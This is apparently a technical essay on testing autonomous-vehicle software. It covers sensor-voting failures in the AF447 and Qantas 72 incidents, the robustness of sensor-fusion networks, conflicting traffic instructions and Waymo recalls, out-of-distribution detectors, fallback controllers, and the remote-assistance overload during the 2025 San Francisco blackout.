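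A failed consistency test doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the test oracle shouldn't require the car to identify the faulty one. It can require driving that is safe under either reading. If one sensor gives a distance of 30 metres and another gives 40, the car would have to be able to stop within 30 metres, but it should not brake so hard that it endangers the traffic behind if the true distance is 40.

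### Median voting and common causes

A third sensor can resolve a disagreement between two others. If the three readings are 30, 31 and 40 metres, the median (the middle value) is 31. If the faulty third sensor gives 400 instead of 40, the average rises from 34 to 154, but the median stays at 31. A single faulty sensor, however wrong, can't push the median outside the range of the two working sensors' readings.

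Two faulty sensors can cause software to reject a correct one. If three sensors read 30, 40 and 41, and 30 is correct, the median is 40, and software that discards outliers will discard the only correct reading. Shared causes of failure can make this much more likely than designers often assume. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail in the same hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as ice or a shared power supply, the chance rises to at least 5 in a million, about 170 times higher.

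A test of the voting logic should therefore corrupt two sensors at once with nearly the same error. Random errors are a poor substitute, since two errors drawn uniformly between −20 and +20 metres fall within 2 metres of each other only about 10% of the time. Errors in opposite directions do not affect the median, because the healthy reading stays in the middle.

On 1 June 2009, a common cause made the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 give false readings. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, measured its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense air pressure. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes while the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic. The speed readings dropped and disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without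 the usual protection against a stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). The false readings lasted about a minute at most, but the pilots did not understand what had happened, and their nose-up commands stalled the aircraft. They never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

The software on flight 447 soon detected that the airspeed readings conflicted and handed control to the crew, who were the fallback. Blocking one probe in a test would have shown only that the other two could outvote it. Exposing the probes' weakness required a test with ice crystals like those in high-altitude clouds, and the BEA asked regulators to study such clouds and revise the certification criteria. To expose the weakness in the fallback, testers needed to simulate the blockage of all three probes at cruising altitude, without warning, and see whether ordinary crews kept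 control.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 another A330, flying as Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth, pitched nose-down twice without a command from its pilots. The first dive threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to how the flight control computers resolved conflicts between sensors, and describes that logic in detail.

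The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One was on the left of the fuselage and two were close together on the right. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one value differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers rejected its source unit for the rest of the flight.

For most other measurements, the computers then used the median. Airbus had chosen a different method for angle of attack because of a test flight in December 1991. On that flight, the two right-hand sensors of an A340, which has the same flight control design, were wrong at the same time and outvoted the correct one on the left. This can happen when an aircraft flies slightly sideways, because the air reaches the two sides of the fuselage differently. Airbus's earlier reviews and safety assessment had not led it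 to change the design.

The new version used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, with a filter against sudden errors:

1. If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, the computers ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample. They did not compare it with sensor 3 or limit how far it could jump.
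3. They then went back to normal averaging, with a limit on how fast the value could change.

A single short spike did no harm because it was over before the 1.2 seconds ended. A sensor that jumped and stayed wrong was also harmless, because the one-second rule rejected it first. The filter failed only if a first spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended.

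On flight 72, the data unit for sensor 1 sent bursts of false values. Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulation by setting sensor 1 to 50.6° at that moment while sensor 2 gave 2.3°. The average was about 26°, so the computers responded as they would to an imminent stall, moving the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) by 10°. The simulation matched the flight recorder when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the pitch.

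Sensor 3 worked correctly throughout, so a plain median would have ignored the spikes. The change that protected the aircraft when two sensors shared an error had also made it vulnerable to badly timed errors from a single sensor.

Extra computers didn't prevent the dives. Each of the three primary flight computers had two channels that checked each other, and Airbus had different teams write the software for them. But the teams worked from the same specification, so every channel contained the same gap. Writing programs independently gives little protection against an error in the specification they share. After the first dive, the computers detected a mismatch between channels and passed control from one to another, and a different computer then commanded the second dive.

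A test with two spikes would have exposed the gap. A tester could run it about 50 times, starting the second spike 40 milliseconds later each time, up to 2 seconds after the first. With spikes 0.4 seconds long, a false value would be present at the critical moment in about ten of those runs. If the second spike instead began at a random time in the following 10 seconds, the chance of hitting that moment would be only 4%. As with missing sensor data, it helps to aim faults at the time limits in the design.

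ATSB reports that Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and judged the design robust to them. In Airbus's experience, any one flight had very few spikes, and the supplier's failure analysis did not include repeated ones. Airbus also told investigators that testing every combination of inputs to such a system was impractical. The dive on flight 72 was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that ATSB found was within the certification limit for a failure of that severity. Random testing at realistic rates would have had almost no chance of finding the failure.

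### When a damaged camera makes the lidar less useful

Neural networks that combine sensors usually learn during training how to mix camera and lidar data, instead of using an explicit vote or average. A conflict can make them perform worse than they would with only one sensor. Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) measured this in *UP-Fuse* for four networks that assign every lidar point to a type of object and to an individual object. The score, panoptic quality, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and tracing them accurately. The researchers trained all four networks with simulated camera loss, then removed the camera data in the test.

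| Network | Lidar-only version | Fusion, both sensors | Fusion, camera lost | Camera lost, compared with lidar-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | −5.0 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | −4.2 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | −4.6 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | −1.2 |

The lidar data were the same in every column. Three of the networks had learned to depend on the camera so much that, without it, they did worse with the lidar than a network trained on lidar alone. A test that reports only the drop from the two-sensor score doesn't show this. Testers should also compare the fusion network with a version trained on the good sensor alone, and treat any score below that version's as a failure of the fusion.

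UP-Fuse, the researchers' own network, comes closest to passing. But IAL's lidar-only version scores 77.0, higher than any of the fusion networks score without camera input. A car that can reliably detect complete camera failure would do better to switch to a separate lidar-only network.

Switching is less attractive when the camera works but gives wrong information. Mohan and colleagues also rotated the assumed alignment between camera and lidar by up to 5°, so that the two sensors placed the same object in different directions. At 5°, IAL lost 8.3 points and fell about five points below its lidar-only version. UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points and stayed slightly above its lidar-only version. A 5° error is well beyond the drift reported on working vehicles. Across failures and misalignment, Mohan and colleagues put the losses of leading fusion networks at 5 to 16 points.

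The researchers also tested the networks in natural darkness, after training them on 630 daytime scenes. The three older networks scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, and UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. Small differences in these scores mean little because the night set had only 15 scenes and lacked four types of object, including buses and traffic cones.

UP-Fuse learns to give bad camera images less weight. In training, the researchers make a damaged copy of a camera image, for example by darkening it. The same image network processes both versions, and the distance between its two outputs measures the effect of the damage. A smaller network learns to predict this distance, *d*, from the damaged copy alone. On the road, where there is no clean copy, UP-Fuse multiplies the camera's contribution in each part of the scene by *e*^(−*d*). A predicted distance of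 0.1 leaves about 90% of the contribution, and a distance of 3 leaves about 5%.

The prediction works best for damage that is easy to see. Its correlation with the true distance was 0.96 for complete camera loss but 0.64 for altered colours, the kind of damage that Tao and colleagues' network barely responded to. Mohan and colleagues credit the weight with the improvement when the sensors are misaligned, but it was trained on image damage that changed brightness and colour rather than geometry, so how much it contributes is unclear. Some of the gain may come from another part of the network, which searches for relevant image data near each lidar point.

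UP-Fuse applies the weight only to the camera and always adds the lidar data at full strength. A misaligned lidar would therefore keep its full influence, even though a tilted lidar was one of the most harmful faults in Tian and colleagues' tests of Apollo. The published robustness tests damage only the camera side or its alignment with the lidar. A tester would also have to damage the lidar data to find out how such a network behaves when the lidar is wrong.

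### Conflicts of meaning

Information can conflict even when every sensor works perfectly. For example, a traffic light may be green while a police officer at the junction holds up a hand to stop traffic. The perception software may identify both signals correctly, but averaging them would send the car slowly into the junction, against the officer's instruction. The software needs a rule about which signal has priority, and traffic law generally gives priority to the officer.

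A map and a row of cones can conflict in a similar way. Suppose the car's map shows an open lane, and the map is wrong about closures only once in a thousand cases. The camera software detects cones across the lane. It does so in 90% of real closures, but also in one open lane in 2,000, perhaps because of cones stacked on a lorry. The chance that the lane is closed is then

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0005) = 64%

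A car that acts on the more likely account would narrowly decide to leave the lane. If the map were ten times more reliable, the probability of a closure would be 15%, and the same car would drive on towards the cones. It should still leave the lane, because an unnecessary lane change does far less harm than driving into a group of road workers. A tester can check for this by running the scene twice with the same cones, once with the closure on the map and once without. The car should stay out of the lane both times.

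Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had several problems with contradictory information. The clearest account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), where Waymo explains to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, why its cars drove past stopped school buses. One driving rule required a car to stay stopped while the bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but another required it to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses. Sometimes a car stopped correctly, then calculated that it might be in the bus's way and moved off.

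Both rules were already in the software, but the conflict appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, which led it to more often classify the vehicle as blocking a bus. Tests of the two rules could have passed in July and failed in September even though neither rule had changed. Engineers therefore need to rerun conflict tests after changing other parts of the software.

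Waymo updated its software to stop the rule about blocking vehicles from overriding the rule about staying stopped. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA was investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it. Correcting the priority between two rules may leave other ways for a car to break the same law.

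### An officer out of view, and a traffic break

In November 2026, after a crash on 8 May, Waymo filed a recall over how its robotaxis behave at junctions where people direct traffic by hand. According to the company's filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times gives a shorter, consistent account and reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall on the 19th.

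The car had evidently recognized the gesture, but it treated losing sight of the officer as permission to go. A test that kept the officer in view throughout would have missed this mistake. After the car has stopped, the tester has to hide the officer for 1, 3, 10 and 30 seconds. Another run should have the officer walk away and normal signals resume, because a car that follows an old instruction forever will block the junction.

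On the day Waymo finished that update, one of its robotaxis tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind them, which clears a stretch of road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes widely shared video of the robotaxi's attempt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Five days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing this incident and the cars' repeated entry into construction zones.

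In a traffic break, police use the movement of their patrol cars to order drivers not to pass. This order contradicts the lane markings and the speed limit, and no sign forbids passing. Video from outside the robotaxi cannot show whether its software failed to recognise the manoeuvre, or recognised it but prioritised something else, such as getting clear of a slow and erratic vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave both kinds of cause for its earlier construction-zone problem, so both are plausible here.

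A simulator can separate the two explanations. The tester recreates the scene and lets the robotaxi's perception software interpret it. If the car tries to pass, the tester runs the scene again but gives the planner the correct interpretation, that police are holding traffic back. If the car still tries to pass, the ranking is wrong, but if it stays behind, the fault is in the perception. The test also needs a scene in which a patrol car is parked on the shoulder with its lights on and the correct response is to pass it slowly. Otherwise engineers could satisfy the test with a car that never passes a police vehicle.

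### Writing an oracle for conflicting instructions

To judge these tests, engineers must first rank the sources of instructions. For a city junction, the order might be police and firefighters, then road workers and crossing guards, then cones and temporary signs, then traffic lights and permanent signs, and finally the map. Local law determines the actual order. Avoiding a collision takes priority over every instruction, so the vehicle should not follow an officer's signal to proceed if it would hit a pedestrian.

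A single ranking is too simple, because wrongly obeying "go" can do far more harm than wrongly obeying "stop". If a passer-by holds up a hand at a green light, perhaps because a child has fallen in the road ahead, a car that stops loses a few seconds. If a passer-by waves the car through a red light, obeying could kill someone. So it makes sense for the car to accept a request to stop from almost anyone, but a request to run a red light only from someone with the authority to make it.

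The next step is to specify the acceptable actions, of which there may be several. For example, if an officer waves a car through a red light, the car might wait ten seconds while a remote operator confirms the gesture. This response is slow but safe, and a test oracle that accepts only immediate obedience would wrongly reject it. The cases and time limits below are invented.

| Situation | Acceptable | Failure |
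|---|---|---|
| Green light, officer signals stop | Stop before the line and wait | Entering the junction |
| The same, then a lorry hides the officer for 10 seconds | Keep waiting | Moving while the officer is hidden |
| Red light, officer waves the car on | Go slowly once the way is clear, or wait up to 15 seconds for remote help | Entering without a clear path, or waiting longer than 15 seconds |
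| Red light, passer-by waves the car on | Wait for green | Entering the junction |
| Green light, passer-by signals stop | Slow or stop, then continue once the road is clearly safe | Driving on at full speed, or still waiting a minute after the road is clear |
| Officer directs the car onto a freeway where it may not drive | Stop out of the way and call for help | Taking the freeway, or driving on against the officer's signal |

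The last case, adapted from a question in Hogan, tests a conflict between the officer's authority and the car's operational design domain. Without the time limits, a car that never moves would pass every test here. The limits also guard against pranks, because under a rule that lets anyone stop a robotaxi, a prankster could otherwise keep it stopped.

Finally, the tester varies who gives the instruction and keeps everything else the same. The person might be an officer in uniform, an officer in a raincoat, a road worker, a crossing guard, a passer-by in a high-visibility vest or a passer-by in ordinary clothes. Six people, two gestures (stop and go), three colours of light and three levels of visibility give 108 combinations, few enough to simulate each one many times. Who gives the instruction also matters when a language model receives conflicting instructions.

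Comparing pairs of runs that differ in one detail is often more informative than the pass rate. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a red light. A raincoat over the uniform shouldn't change the car's response, because the officer has the same authority with or without it. If the car obeys the uniformed officer in 50 runs out of 50 and the officer in the raincoat in 31, it has probably learned to recognise a uniform rather than a person directing traffic. Replacing the officer with a passer-by should change the response. If it doesn't, the car is obeying the gesture without checking who made it, and tests in which only police officers wave would not reveal this.

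## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike a learned component's training data. For example, a car that has learned to recognise people directing traffic by their uniforms will eventually meet an off-duty nurse directing traffic around a crash. A neural network normally still produces an answer in the usual format for such an input, often with high confidence, and the planner acts on it. Many designs therefore add a detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is, and a fallback that takes over when the score passes a threshold.

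### Scoring unfamiliarity

Inside a perception network, every image becomes a list of numbers called features. Familiar images produce features that cluster together, so one natural score is the distance between a new image's features and that cluster. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

Here *z* is the new list of features, *μ* is the average list in the training data, and Σ is the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. According to the 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, researchers often prefer this measure to ordinary distance because it accounts for the covariance.

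Mahalanobis distance can differ greatly from ordinary distance. Suppose two features track the length and height of road users, in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9 because long vehicles are usually tall. A lorry scores (2, 2) and a bicycle towing a canoe scores (2, −2). Both are 2.8 from the average by ordinary distance, but the lorry's Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 and the bicycle's is 8.9, because long road users are rarely low.

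To set the threshold, engineers run the detector on familiar images that they kept out of training, and choose a value that only, say, 1% of them exceed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for such detectors, lists as a weakness the method's reliance on data that form a rough ellipse around one average. If the training data form two clusters, cars and pedestrians, the detector may treat a strange object halfway between them as ordinary. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the method often misses unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. This is a problem for a self-driving car, because most of a real network's features would register the cyclist towing the canoe as an ordinary cyclist.

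Another score measures disagreement among several models, known as an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes the standard method. Several networks are trained on the same data from different random starting points, and the score is the spread of their predictions. Suppose five networks predict how far to the side a cyclist will be in two seconds. For an ordinary cyclist, a case common in the training data, they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, a standard deviation of 0.06 metres. For the cyclist with the canoe, a case with few or no training examples, they predict −0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 metres. The average is still 1.0, but the standard deviation is 1.1 metres.

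An ensemble requires engineers to train and run several networks, which *Mimir* (2025) cites as a drawback for driving. The networks may also all miss the same hazard. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that networks predicting what the car will observe may not disagree about a vehicle the car can't observe. If a van hides a cyclist, for example, all five networks may predict the same empty lane.

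Conformal prediction can set the threshold for either score with a guarantee about false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) recorded 19 successful runs of a surgical robot and used the highest score from any of them as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

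By the same reasoning, a 1% rate would take 99 runs, and a rate of one in 10,000 would take 9,999. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the researchers might have recorded. In about one set in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%), the threshold is so low that more than 10% of successful runs will exceed it.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a useless detector can satisfy it by almost never raising an alarm. It also requires the calibration runs and the new run to be independent and from the same distribution, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states. If the threshold was set using summer drives, the guarantee doesn't cover the false-alarm rate in winter. Some robotics work also skips the small correction that makes the arithmetic exact. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which lets the threshold change over the course of a task, uses the uncorrected percentile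 and so treats its error rate as approximate.

Testers need at least three numbers for a detector: the share of failures it flags, the share of successful runs it does not flag, and how early it raises the alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses all three. A detector that raises an alarm at the first instant of every run gets perfect scores on the first and third, but it is useless because it also flags every successful run.

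### Why most alarms are false

The surgical-robot researchers tested their detectors on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. On such a set, a detector that catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of successful runs would produce 304 correct alarms and about one false one. Real driving has very different proportions. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is novel and the same detector meets a million situations:

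| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. If the car meets one situation every ten seconds, it raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes and meets a novel situation about once every 28 hours.

Catching all 100 novel situations instead of 95 would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, because there would still be 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would raise the share to 49%, but that requires a higher threshold, which misses more novel situations. If a second detector had to agree and the two made independent errors, the share would be 47%, but they would catch 90% of novel situations instead of 95%. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, since conditions such as heavy rain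 may well affect both detectors.

What the car does after an alarm therefore matters as much as the detector. Easing off slightly for a few seconds does little harm even if 99 alarms in 100 are false, but stopping in traffic every 17 minutes would be dangerous in itself. Experiments on driving software also suggest that the response matters. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that generates many candidate paths and measures their spread. A simple rule based on that uncertainty raised its driving score in the CARLA simulator by 1.7%. In *Centaur* (2025), switching to a fallback notably lowered the driving score whichever measure of uncertainty triggered it. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the scores and simulators differ, and some sensible caution will lower a score that rewards progress. *Centaur*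 instead adjusts the network on the spot when it is uncertain, which improved the safety parts of the score and kept the car moving. This can't help when the network is confidently wrong, as it is in one of the paper's published examples.

Designers often suppress false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row before the system responds, as with the sensor comparisons described earlier, but the system can then miss a real hazard. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares its own monitor for driving software with rival monitors, one of which intervened only after three consecutive uncertainty warnings. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, the warnings never lasted that long, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian.

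In another encounter in the comparison, animals were crossing the road. A monitor based on safe-distance rules requested braking, but the software scored that proposal below the original plan and carried on, and the car braked too late. These two encounters were chosen for display by the makers of a competing monitor, so they don't show how often such failures happen, but they do give testers a reason to record the alarm and the car's response separately.

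### Handing over to a simpler controller

The simplex architecture has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them without comparing how well their plans score. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller need not do the complex one's job. A robotaxi's simple controller, for example, has to brake, keep its lane and perhaps pull over, but it doesn't have to find a passenger's front door.

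The trigger for falling back may be an out-of-distribution alarm or a sensor fault. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes using falling confidence in the assumptions behind a safety proof. In the classic design, the trigger is the vehicle's physical state. Engineers work out the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the vehicle safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the vehicle. If that state is outside the set, the module hands over before the command is carried out, because the trusted controller couldn't recover from there.

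Detection delay is the first thing to test. The car in the earlier braking example travels at 10 metres per second, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it stops in 9.25 metres. If a hazard appears 12 metres ahead, that leaves 2.75 metres, or 0.275 seconds, for detection. If the monitor updates ten times a second and needs three consecutive warnings, the third arrives between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds after the hazard appears, depending on where in the cycle it appeared. The car stops in time in about three runs out of four. In the rest it hits the hazard, at up to 2 metres per second. A tester who runs this once will probably record a pass, so the tester has to repeat the run, moving the onset in steps of about 10 milliseconds across the whole cycle.

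The state at handover matters because the safe set changes with conditions. At 14 metres per second, the same car needs 16.5 metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, it needs 15.5 metres on a wet road that halves its braking. If the decision module still uses the dry-road figure of 9.25 metres, it will switch to the trusted controller too late to avoid a collision. Testers can check the boundary of the safe set without the complex controller. They start the trusted controller in states just inside the supposed boundary, at various speeds, steering angles and levels of grip, and see whether it recovers from every one.

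A fallback may depend on the thing that failed. The dependencies below are invented, but any design will have some of its own.

| Fallback | What it needs | A trigger that disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop in the lane | Brakes, wheel-speed sensors | Brake fault |
| Pull over to the right | A view of the right-hand side, a map of places to stop | Right-hand camera or lidar failure |
| Wait for remote advice | Working cameras, a mobile connection, a free member of staff | Network outage, or too many requests |
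| Drive back to the depot | Nearly everything | Nearly anything |

Testers should pair every trigger with every fallback that it can start. Suppose a car pulls over safely in a test where a software command sets off the alarm and all the sensors are working. The same car might pull over into a cyclist it can't detect if a failed right-hand camera sets off the alarm.

Switching back to the complex controller also needs testing. If the decision module returns control as soon as the alarm clears, an intermittent fault can make the two controllers alternate several times a second. The path-tracking design therefore makes the vehicle settle under the trusted controller for a minimum time, called the dwell time, before the complex one resumes. The natural test is to trigger and clear the alarm at intervals slightly shorter and slightly longer than the dwell time.

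A fallback can also keep the vehicle safe without getting it where it needs to go. In simulated highway tests, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected faulty high-level commands and found that conventional safety monitors didn't detect them, because the car did nothing physically unsafe. For example, a car could avoid every collision but take the wrong exit. The framework's results depended on both early detection and recovery.

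### When stopping is not safe enough

The minimal risk condition is the state that a fallback is meant to reach. For a robotaxi this is often a controlled stop, and companies rely on it heavily. In early 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected letters from robotaxi and self-driving truck companies. Motional wrote that its cars move to a safe position and stop if they lose contact with remote staff, and Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. The senator's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, points out that such plans assume the car can get off the road without the advice it has just lost.

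The safety of a stop depends heavily on where the car stops. A driver who approaches at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 104 metres to stop. On a curve or in fog, a robotaxi standing in a freeway lane may not be visible from that far away. For this case, Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. This suggests that cars rarely get stuck in freeway lanes, but it also means that the only evidence that the tool works comes from training.

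Conditions can be unfamiliar because of the time as well as the place. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of robotaxis, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), a robotaxi stopped in the middle of a flooded crossing and other traffic had to drive around it. Waymo had already issued a recall in May, after another robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Stopping was the lesser mistake, but a human driver would usually have turned round.

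Under the standard SAE J3016, which sorts automated driving into levels, a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written about a night when a great many cars stopped, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of this condition is too weak and needs a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which relies on a person to step in. His proposal would give testers a clearer oracle, because stopping would no longer be enough for a pass.

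### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance staff and waits at the junction for their answer. The staff advise the car but don't steer or brake it.

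Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to California's public utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation requests rose far above its usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

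The company's blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, 829 cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that not all the stops were at dark signals and that ordinary congestion caused some of them. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. The account also reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

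Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four signals for each long stop. A success rate per junction therefore looks tolerable, but it misses most of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent much of the time on hold. One call, including the hold, lasted 53 minutes. The same event had therefore also created a queue for the second fallback, asking Waymo to move the car. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had officially stopped.

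According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, said that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Nothing in the cars seems to have broken, but they were designed to wait at the junction for an answer, and that design stopped working once hundreds of them needed answers at the same time. In ISO's terms, that is much closer to a functional insufficiency than to a fault.

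Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. At the hearing it also described a triage system for urgent problems. The marking only covers blackouts, so a flood or an earthquake could still fill the same queue with other kinds of requests.

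### A fallback that works for one car

An example with invented figures shows how such a queue grows and why small outages gave so little warning. Ten remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute. In a blackout, each moving car stops once every 10 minutes at a junction where it requests confirmation, and it waits there for the reply.

| Cars in the area | Requests per minute if no car had to queue | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
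|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 30 seconds |
| 150 | 15 | About 7 | About 30 seconds |
| 300 | 30 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 600 | 60 | 400 | 20 minutes |

With 300 cars, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The queue grows until 100 cars are stopped and the other 200 send only 20 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with. With 600 cars, still only 200 are moving, and the 400 stopped cars are in effect obstacles.

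The individual car is the same in every row. A test of one car at one dark signal passes, and so does a trial with 150.

The staff may also answer more slowly if the scenes become more confusing. If each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the 300-car fleet has 167 cars stopped for 12.5 minutes each. Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue can make delays keep growing in a similar way. He notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival may release a car that is still blocked by another.

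To clear the queue for 600 cars, the operator would need 30 staff instead of ten. Or it could make the cars ask for human checks a fifth as often, which would cut the total to 12 requests a minute, well within what ten people can handle. This is why an operator might mark a blackout region, but doing so removes four fifths of the human checks, so somebody has to show that the cars cross dark junctions safely without them.

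Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio falls between the last two rows, but we can't infer Waymo's waiting times from it, because the rates in the example are made up and robotaxi companies don't publish theirs. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that it plans staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage, and that most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. In a blackout, however, mileage doesn't predict the number of requests, and many of the cars do wait for an answer.

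A load test would expose the problem before the next outage. The operator connects a simulated fleet to its real request software, with real staff on an ordinary shift, and turns off every traffic light in a simulated district at once. It then increases the number of cars in steps, from the current fleet size to beyond it, up to the size it expects in a year or two. The aim is to find the fleet size at which waiting times rise sharply, since passing the test at today's size doesn't show how close that limit is.

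The test oracle has to cover both how quickly the fleet's requests are answered and how long its cars block the street. Reasonable limits might be that 95% of requests receive an answer within 30 seconds, that no car stands in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and that a car blocking an emergency vehicle moves within one minute. An average waiting time would hide the few cars that matter most. Timing should also continue after the operator suspends the service, given what happened in San Francisco after 6 pm.

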